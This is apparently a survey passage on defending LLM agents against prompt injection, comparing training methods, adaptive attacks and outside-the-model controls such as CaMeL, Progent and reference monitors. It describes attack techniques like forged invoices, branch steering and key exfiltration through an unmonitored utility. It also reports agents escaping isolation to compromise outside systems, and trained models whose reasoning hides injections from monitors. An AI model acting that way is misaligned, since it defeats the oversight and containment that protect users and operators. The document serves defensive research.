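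Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, point out a weakness in grading whole responses. An attacked model often summarizes the invoice correctly and then adds whatever the injection asked for. Such a response is neither y⁺ nor y⁻, and a single grade can't show the model which part was wrong.

Their method grades every token. The model in training responds to an attacked input, and a frozen copy of the original model then reads the same response alongside a clean version of the input, with the injection removed. The feedback on token zₜ is

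Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | clean input, earlier tokens) − log π(zₜ | attacked input, earlier tokens)

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5 given the attacked input but 0.005 given the clean one. Then Aₜ = log 0.01 ≈ −4.6, and training makes the word less likely. A word about the invoice that has a probability of 0.5 given either input scores zero, so training doesn't push its probability up or down.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3.6-27B, using the same training data for each. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacking model against each version and gave it ten tries per case.

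| Training | Text tasks, fixed attacks | Text tasks, adaptive attacks | Agent tasks, fixed attacks | Agent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| One reward per response | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign, the latest version of SecAlign, looks like a large improvement until the attacker adapts, when it is barely better than no training. SecOPD's 9.0% is a real advance, achieved by training mostly on simple injections. Its average utility across seven tests matched the undefended model's, but the training had odd side effects. The researchers examined 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model got right, and in 20 of them the SecOPD model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. It also learned to reason as if no injection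 were present, so a monitor reading its reasoning would get no warning.

The 9.0% figure is not an upper limit. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also presents a defense described below, tested a different adaptive attack on 40 agent tasks, with up to 248 tries per task. The attack succeeded 30% of the time against SecOPD and 70% of the time against the undefended model. Both SecOPD and StruQ also need the harness to mark untrusted text correctly.

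### Giving data its own representation

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "pay" gets the same embedding in the manager's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to use the surrounding text to tell instructions from data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks the difference in the embeddings themselves. It splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Instructions keep their usual embeddings. The rotation adds no parameters to train and preserves the relations among data words, so the model can reuse most of what it has already learned.

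An attacker can't forge the rotation through text, because the software applies it based on where the text came from. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no attack examples, and compared them with standard models that had the same training and had markers around the data. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections in text and from 15.3% to 8.8% on a set involving code. On two harder sets, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. An earlier design, which added a learned vector to each embedding instead of rotating it, made almost no difference on these tests.

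Two further experiments help explain the result. In an ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the first layer on. When the researchers gave injected words ordinary instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, the model obeyed the injections almost twice as often, so the rotation causes some of the resistance. But even with the rotation, the model obeyed some injections that a probe could identify as data, which fits the evidence from role probes that models don't always use the information a probe can read.

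The tests covered single exchanges, not agents that work through many steps. ASIDE would also not prevent agent data injection, because it would apply the same rotation to the real sender's name and a forged one, since both are data.

### Attackers who know the defense

Researchers usually test a defense against existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can study a defense and look for its weak points. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, attacked 12 published defenses, using whichever method they thought most likely to work against each. Three of their four methods were automated, and each of these repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. One followed the model's gradients,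 one trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one searched through variations of promising text. The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% each |
| Wording of the prompt | RPO (jailbreaks) | 96–98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
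| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. In their original evaluations, most of the 12 defenses had attack success rates near zero. Meta-SecAlign's was 2% on the same agent benchmark where Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. The team followed each defense's own test procedure, so the rates don't rank the defenses. On a subset of scenarios where the team could compare people with automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

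These attackers had more computing power and feedback than a thief who sends a company one email. The 96% figure means that a determined attacker could find a working injection for nearly every task, not that 96% of malicious emails would work. Nasr and colleagues defend giving attackers these advantages by arguing that security research normally assumes a capable opponent who knows the design. They add that a test can never prove a defense robust, and can at best show that people tried hard to break it and failed.

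They attribute the failure of trained defenses to training on fixed sets of examples. In image recognition, they note, only training that generates new attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness. But SecOPD held up much better than Meta-SecAlign under adaptive attack, even though its training injections were simple and mostly of one type, so the kind of feedback a model gets in training evidently matters too.

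### More examples of the same trick

If fixed examples are too narrow, a developer might use automated tools to generate thousands of working injections and train the agent to resist them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection makes an agent safer, using two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran each tool against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

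The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. The highest success rate among the three attacks was 47.5% against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other. They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method in which the model imitates good responses. They also built a third attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which the last column refers to.

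| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's examples | PISmith's examples | PIPETTE-Red's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the more vulnerable model in three of the four settings, but the test was small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 that the researchers had picked because simple attacks already worked on them. If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The gaps in the other three settings are one or two tasks each. The test also compared two trained models, so it doesn't show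 that PISmith's examples made a model more vulnerable than it would have been without training.

He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept reusing a few techniques. Rewarding a tool for each success encourages it to repeat what works. Both tools include a check meant to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy its check with superficial changes to the text. To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection worked, reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques, and scored how well the list accounted for attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds.

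PIPETTE-Red gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique not yet on the list. Its score reached about 0.60, and its examples gave the best result in all four settings. It also had the largest collection for both models, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so size alone does no harm. The results suggest that variety is the cause, but nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgment, and the collections differed in size and sampling as well as variety.

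The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest observation tries to redirect it, and then whether the planned action serves a goal the user authorized. As in SecOPD, training gives feedback on individual tokens. The success rate of the stronger of two adaptive attacks fell from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained on its instruction hierarchy. Without attacks, both models' utility stayed within about one point of the original.

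The attacker in those tests was a model with only 4 billion parameters. It succeeded 12.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the same benchmark. Even without any defense, it succeeded only 17.5% of the time, so a stronger attacker might do much better against PIPETTE too.

### The inseparability argument

Better training keeps lowering the rates, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that it can't guarantee a rate of zero as long as instructions and data pass through the same representations.

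Their argument begins with a guessing game. Someone sees one internal state of the model and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each equally likely in advance. Let P be the distribution of states for trusted text and Q the distribution for untrusted text. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states A:

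TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The best strategy is to find the set A with the largest difference and guess "trusted" whenever the state falls inside it. This guess is right with probability ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)), which equals ½(1 + TV), so the smallest possible error is

P = ½(1 − TV)

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of the model's internal states on trusted and untrusted text is 0.98. For example, one set of states might contain 99% of trusted text and 1% of untrusted text. The error is then ½ × (1 − 0.98) = 0.01, so even the best possible reader of those states would misjudge about 100 passages in every 10,000.

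That is an average over ordinary text, and an attacker can do better by choosing text that lands in the overlap. Pant and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, in which TV is the smallest distance the attacker can achieve. They expect that distance to shrink as attackers gain resources but do not prove it.

The rest of the argument has two steps. First, untrusted text influences the model's decisions through the same attention mechanism as trusted text, and an agent that gave it no attention could not use it. Second, training covers finitely many examples, while one message can take endlessly many forms, so good behavior on the examples doesn't guarantee good behavior on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no method working only inside such a model can guarantee "semantic-faithful control", meaning that decisions such as whether to use a tool depend on what untrusted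 text means and never on its encoding.

The last step of the proof shows that examples can't certify a model, but the proof then concludes that every model must fail, even though that is a stronger claim. Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to injection. An agent that obeyed every order in its mail, however the sender phrased it, would satisfy semantic-faithful control perfectly.

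### Do the representations overlap?

The distributions of trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap at the input, because a word has the same embedding whoever wrote it. But a model makes its decisions from later states, which also reflect the surrounding text and the role labels. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap in those states too.

They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 system prompts and 300 user messages. The maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between the two groups, rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by the last layer measured. They take this as evidence of substantial overlap throughout. But maximum mean discrepancy doesn't convert into total variation. With their settings it can reach about 1.41, and two groups with no overlap can score well below that. They also compared two kinds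 of writing, although the assumption is about the source of the text.

*ASIDE* provides evidence against the assumption for ordinary text. It found that instructions can be reliably separated from data after several layers even in standard models, so TV for its test text may be close to 1. But attackers don't write ordinary text, and the role-confusion experiments produced tool results that a model represented much like its own reasoning. The assumption is therefore plausible for attacks, though nobody has measured the overlap used in the formula.

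The theorem excludes three kinds of system. The first processes trusted and untrusted text in separate networks connected only through a restricted interface. The second blocks or permanently labels attention from untrusted text to the parts of the model that make decisions. The third uses software outside the model to decide which tools the agent may use.

Pant and colleagues seem too generous when they say that ASIDE also provides the separation their result requires. The rotation removes the overlap at the input, but instructions and data then pass through the same layers, and nothing forces those layers to preserve the difference. By their own description, a design exempt from their result would need a label that survives every layer unchanged. ASIDE's remaining failures also show that making the source of text identifiable isn't enough to control what the model does.

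### A small chance, many times over

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, reach a similar conclusion without a theorem. Training a model never to do something gives a guarantee that is "inherently conditional and statistical", because it depends on what the model reads. If a guard is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

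Small chances of success add up over repeated attempts, as OpenAI's human testers found. After the instruction-hierarchy training, a single attempt succeeded only about 0.4% of the time, down from 1.5%. But the testers made an average of 52 attempts per task, and they eventually succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks. Training made the attack slower and more expensive, which will stop some attackers, but it doesn't guarantee that the next attempt will fail, and sending another email costs almost nothing.

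Lower rates on these tests are also weak evidence that an agent won't act on false information. PIPETTE's second check lets observations supply facts for the user's goal but not set new goals. Like AlignmentCheck, it could therefore approve a payment to a forged account number or to a finance company that falsely claims to own the debt.

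## Enforcing the separation outside the model

Training can't guarantee that a stranger's message won't mislead an email assistant, so some designers limit what a misled assistant can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that an agent built on current models can follow this rule and still do every task a user might think of, so each of their six design patterns makes the agent less general.

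### CaMeL and the invoice

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the work and a second, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and tracks where every value came from.

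Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The planning model sees this request but no mail. It writes a short program along these lines:

```
message = newest(search_mail("the supplier"))
bill    = ask_reader("Find the amount and account number", message)
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the message with a tag marking it as from an outside sender. For the second line, it passes the message to the reading model, which returns an amount and an account number. The interpreter tags both as derived from the email. Before running the third line, it applies the payment policy, a small function that can examine the tags as well as the values. If the company accepts account numbers only from the manager or the address book, the check fails and the interpreter blocks the payment.

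In this design, a hidden order to forward the whole inbox fails because only the reading model sees it, that model can't call tools, and the program has no line that forwards mail. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, finds that an injection can't add a tool call, whatever the reading model answers. The injection can still make the answer wrong, for instance by getting the reading model to return the thief's account number. The tags are there to catch this. In a similar example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a recipient's address taken from an email stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it.

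The tags also record who may see a value, so a policy can keep private information from reaching outsiders. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an agent that handles private notes alongside an outsider's email. The policy blocks every message that would reveal the notes, but an attacker who can see the contents of refused requests may still learn something about the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool reveals nothing about them.

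All of this depends on the policies, and Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that someone has to write a correct and complete policy for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also objects to CaMeL's planning language, a restricted form of Python, because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

### Fixed plans and permission rules

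In the simpler plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside, and nothing it reads later can add to the list. The agent can still use what it reads to fill in the details of those calls. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar event can't change the recipient or add a step, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

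For the invoice, the plan would be to search the mail, open the newest message and pay, with the account number left blank. The thief couldn't get the assistant to make a second payment but could redirect the one the manager asked for. CaMeL also fixes the plan in advance, but it uses tags to check where the details came from.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's loop unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of permission rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. A company could write a permanent rule allowing payments only to accounts in the address book. Where no permanent rule applies, a language model writes rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

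In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from a colleague. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules that permit both. A solver, which settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

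A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it permits nothing the old one didn't. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. If a malicious email persuades the model to propose a rule for writing to a stranger, the solver will flag the proposal, however reasonable it sounds.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. These tests did not use the guarantee, because the researchers set the software to approve every expansion, as a careless user might. The low rates therefore depended heavily on the judgment of the model that wrote the rules. Rules written from the request alone, with no later updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were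 expansions, so this review would take little time.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. Some of Choi and colleagues' attacks with forged records stayed within those permissions.

### The cost in finished work

Published utility figures for these designs differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, while Shi and colleagues list its effect on utility as a drawback. In Choi and colleagues' tests with forged data, an agent under CaMeL's strictest setting finished little more than a third of its tasks.

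*SPA* shows where such losses come from. Its planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs, and software checks the plan before carrying it out. Every value has a level of trust, t, and a value computed from several others is only as trustworthy as the least trusted of them:

t(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = min(t(x₁), …, t(xₙ))

An action that requires a high level can't use values below that level, and a condition that depends on such values can't trigger it. With this rule on, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but utility fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang found that most of the loss came from plans that passed tool results to more sensitive actions, which many legitimate jobs need to do.

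The same labels protect stored information. If the manager has the assistant save an invoice's details on Monday and pay the invoice on Tuesday, Tuesday's planner receives only a description of the stored item. The system retrieves the account number during execution, with its original label. On a version of AgentDojo with several consecutive requests, the attack success rate was 0.2%, but the rule lowered utility from 62.5% to 35.3%.

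Planning without looking is even harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because each click depends on what has just appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for whatever might come up, such as a cookie banner or a login page. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

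That figure was obtained without any policy on data, because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. Foerster and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this, in what they call branch steering, by placing a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for dealing with cookie banners, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

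*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a design in which the planner asks the user sooner. If a task depends on a critical value that the user hasn't given and no approved source can supply, the planner asks for it before work begins and trusts the answer for that request only. The assistant would ask the manager for the supplier's account number before opening any mail. The thief's invoice could then do no harm, but the manager would have to look up a number that the assistant was supposed to find.

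### When the agent must act on what it reads

These designs work best when the user's request already settles what the agent should do. An outside document may supply a value, such as the amount due, or a fact that determines the next step, such as whether the bill is overdue and should be paid today. A planner can prepare for these by leaving a blank for the value and writing a branch for each case. But if the manager tells the assistant to do whatever the accountant's email asks, the steps are in the email, so a planner that never sees it can't write them.

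Wang and colleagues judged in their survey that 34 of 41 published defenses, including CaMeL, can't support context-dependent tasks on their own. They built a benchmark called AgentPI around five kinds of context dependence, each with a matching attack. The examples in the table apply their categories to the email assistant.

| What the task involves | Example | What the attacker's text does |
|---|---|---|
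| Using a tool the user named | "Check the balance next" | Gets the agent to use a different tool |
| Filling in a value | "Pay the amount on the invoice" | Changes the amount or account |
| Choosing a branch | "Pay today if it's overdue" | Invents the condition |
| Comparing or calculating | "Accept the lowest quote" | Distorts the comparison |
| Following delegated instructions | "Do what the accountant's email asks" | Adds a command to the email |

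Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses with GPT-4o-mini, not including CaMeL. The strongest were Progent and MELON. MELON reruns the agent on a masked version of its input and compares the tool calls. Both defenses cut the success rates of the first and last attacks in the table to nearly zero, because those attacks require actions that a check on tool calls can flag as unauthorized. They helped much less with the other three, where the agent uses a permitted tool for a bad reason.

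Progent's utility on these tasks was below 30%. It also finished in 79% of the time the undefended agent took, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals. These results differ sharply from those in Progent's own paper, and the survey had listed Progent among the seven defenses that could handle such tasks. The settings may explain part of the gap. In the main tests by Shi and colleagues, the software approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, whereas an agent limited to its initial permissions could not follow instructions it discovered along the way.

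Task Shield, which has another model check each action against the user's goal, took 3.1 times as long as running with no defense, and MELON took 1.9 times as long. Marking outside text with delimiters or paraphrasing it barely changed utility but offered little protection.

### Tracing the evidence behind a payment

An alternative is to let the agent read whatever it needs, but examine its reasons before it acts. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a graph of everything the agent has read and done, with arrows showing what led to what. The audit of an invoice payment would go as follows.

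1. ARGUS puts the system prompt and the manager's request in the graph and extracts limits from the request, for example that the job is to pay one supplier's bill.
2. When the agent opens the invoice, a helper model splits it into passages and marks each one benign or anomalous. A passage claiming that company policy requires an extra service charge would be anomalous if nothing the agent had looked up mentioned such a policy.
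3. When the agent proposes a payment, a helper traces the amount and the account number back through the graph to the passages that support them.
4. If any of that support is anomalous, another check asks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same values.
5. A last check compares the whole action with the limits from the first step. If either check fails, ARGUS blocks the payment and tells the agent what to verify before trying again.

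Anomalous passages stay in the agent's context. Deleting them lowered utility in early experiments, because many were harmless as long as the agent didn't base an action on them.

AgentPI was small and its developers had not released it, so Weng and colleagues built their own benchmark, AgentLure. It has 40 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, each tested with eight different attacks, for 320 cases. The attacks are written to fit their surroundings and arrive through tool results, tool descriptions, documents, memories, installed skills and messages from other agents. Both the agent and ARGUS ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows some of the results.

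| Defense | Attack success | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Delimiters around outside text | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| Tool list fixed from the request | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT (expected plan, checked as the agent works) | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

ARGUS let through 12 of the 320 attacks, prevented the agent from completing two of the 37 tasks it could otherwise complete, and used 24% more tokens. MELON let through only five attacks but prevented the agent from completing 11 tasks. Although ARGUS stopped most attacks, an agent under attack finished about a third of its tasks with it, slightly fewer than with no defense (last column).

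Of the four checks, marking passages matters most. When the researchers treated every passage as benign, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%. Removing any one of the other three raised it to between 7.5% and 11.2%.

In an adaptive test, the people who wrote the attacks revised them with full knowledge of ARGUS and a record of how it had handled the originals. The overall success rate rose only to 5.9%, but it rose from 2.5% to 15.0% for messages handed over by another agent, which normally contain claims about what someone wanted earlier. Each finished rewrite was tried only once, whereas Nasr and colleagues' attackers could keep revising, and they broke defenses that had looked at least as strong.

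One of the rewritten attacks forged the invoice itself, so the thief's account number was the only one available. Every step from the request to the payment made sense, and ARGUS approved the payment. Weng and colleagues regard this as a failure to authenticate the document, which their method does not try to do. They suggest using signed records and comparing the document with other records.

### An auditor that never reads the mail

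ARGUS's helper models read the same hostile text as the agent, so the text may mislead them too. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps that text away from its auditor, which is also a language model. The auditor sees the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed tool call and a bare record of earlier steps with short summaries of their results. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves a goal the user set, and whether the arguments match the people and things the user mentioned. If the call fails a check, the auditor explains why, and the agent gets one chance to revise the call.

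Ying and colleagues tested AgentVisor on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor. The most effective of seven kinds of attack succeeded 45.14% of the time with no defense and 0.69% with AgentVisor. Without attacks, the agent completed 85% of its tasks with or without the auditor, but took 1.4 times as long with it. Under attack, the agent finished 66.67% of its tasks when it could revise and try again after being blocked, compared with 13.33% when the auditor could only block.

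AgentDojo's requests usually spell out what the user wants, so a blind auditor can compare the action with the request. But the manager who asks for the latest invoice to be paid doesn't give an account number, so the auditor would have to rely on the summary of an earlier step. If that summary contained the thief's number, the payment would look consistent. If it contained no number, the auditor couldn't confirm a genuine one either.

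### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, makes the general case for enforcement outside the model. An operating system does not rely on the programs it runs to behave well. When a program asks for a file, the system decides by its own rules whether to grant access. The paper argues that agents should work the same way, with a reference monitor (software that permits or refuses each action under an explicit policy) between the model and anything worth protecting.

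Such a monitor applies the same rules regardless of why the model proposed an action, so it blocks a forbidden payment whether the model fell for a thief's trick, made a mistake or had goals of its own. People can also read the rules and check them against a specification. If they remove a permission, everything the old rules blocked stays blocked, whereas retraining a model to resist one attack may weaken it against another.

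The paper supports this with eleven real attacks on agents. In one, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but exempted a common network utility. A prompt hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and leak them through that utility. A more cautious model might have refused, but a rule covering every route out of the machine would have stopped the leak whatever the model did.

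The paper argues that controls outside the model are needed even if models improve, because a model has to interpret what the user authorized, and a small change in the input can change the interpretation. It acknowledges that defenses inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering work, slow agents down and make them less useful. It favors using both, as Claude Code now does by combining a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach.

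Another objection is that capable models will break out of whatever confines them. In an incident at OpenAI, agents in internal training and evaluation runs had some of their safeguards switched off but were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, they used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate and to get around the network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

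The paper argues that the containment failed because it was incomplete, since the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf that no monitor checked. That account is fair, but it means engineers must find every indirect route before the agent does. Although the incident is a reason to doubt any particular sandbox, it hardly justifies relying on the model alone, because the models were what the sandbox had to contain.

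Writing the policy is a harder problem. An app on a phone does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's job changes with every request, and someone or something has to translate "don't share anything sensitive" into exact rules. Existing systems typically have a language model do this and don't validate the result. The paper calls for a way to verify the translation, but acknowledges that any automatic comparison between ordinary language and formal rules will be uncertain. The monitor can therefore guarantee that the agent obeys the policy, but not that the policy matches what the user meant.

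### Why perfect separation would not be enough

The position paper would welcome a model that provably kept instructions apart from data, but argues, in line with Pant and colleagues' theorem, that persistent attackers will probably always get around separation inside a model. It also argues that success would leave two problems unsolved. Hostile data can end up in the arguments of a tool call even when the agent obeys only its user, as the thief's account number does. And a useful agent sometimes has to follow instructions it finds, such as a web service's documentation on how to use it. Separation would identify those instructions but wouldn't determine which of them the agent should follow.

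Web browsers face a similar problem because pages load code from elsewhere. A browser can usually identify the address each script came from and restrict what the script can do. But an agent often can't tell where an instruction came from, and has no dependable way to limit the instruction's authority.

The paper therefore also calls for tracking where information goes, as CaMeL does. But once a model has read several sources together, software has to treat its output as depending on all of them. After a few steps, every value may carry the label of every source, so the labels no longer help tell values apart. Researchers might learn to measure how much each source influenced an output, for example by removing one and seeing what changes, but this remains an open problem.

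Strict tracking also needs exceptions, or the assistant could never pay a new supplier. In one kind, which security engineers call endorsement, an authorized person or rule lets untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose. The manager could phone the supplier and then endorse the new account number for this payment. Digital signatures might reduce these calls, since a policy could give more weight to documents with a verified origin. But an invoice sent from the supplier's hacked mailbox could carry a valid signature.

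## How often current agents are misled

The outside protection an email assistant needs depends on how often hostile text would mislead it. Developers publish test results on this in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five tests of Claude Fable 5.1. The attacker's attempts succeeded 0.07% of the time in one test and 56.87% of the time in another.

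The figures are one release old, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version on November 9. The range is still informative because it comes from testing the same model with different attackers and surrounding software.

### One model, five tests

The first test uses attacks written by people. Gray Swan, a security company, holds public contests in which participants try to hijack leading models. It worked with AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to build a benchmark from contest attacks that succeeded against many models. The current version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which the agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacks aim to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. Against Fable 5.1, an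 attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one try and 1.0% with 15.

For a browser test, Anthropic took attacks that professional red-teamers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer ones. The other three tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks during training. Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade on the coding scenarios. It had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks.

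The table shows the results of these four tests with and without safeguards against injection. The main safeguard is a set of probes that scan each tool result before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a classifier also blocked dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Tries per scenario | Successful tries, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful tries, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
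|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, reused attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios, so the better attacker accounts for most of the sixfold difference. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment with no safeguards. By September, the newer Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. The February attacker was probably too weak to find the earlier model's vulnerabilities, since Opus 5 is unlikely to be that much worse than its predecessor.

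Anthropic regards the newer Shade as a stress test because it trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the task and risks detection with each failure. But the testing was lenient in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the older Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. It was never trained on Fable 5.1's own mistakes, while a criminal with an ordinary account could practice on the current model.

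The probes stopped more than three quarters of the newer Shade's successful attacks but fully protected only two of the 38 broken scenarios. They would therefore help much more against an attacker who sends one email than against one who can send 200. The browser result looks better, but zero broken scenarios out of 110 is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.7%, and the red-teamers had written those attacks for an older model.

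### When an older model answers

Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 fooled an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The product includes a classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and when it detects one, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. Coding tasks often triggered the classifier. In the test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. With the newer Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 attacks that reached it.

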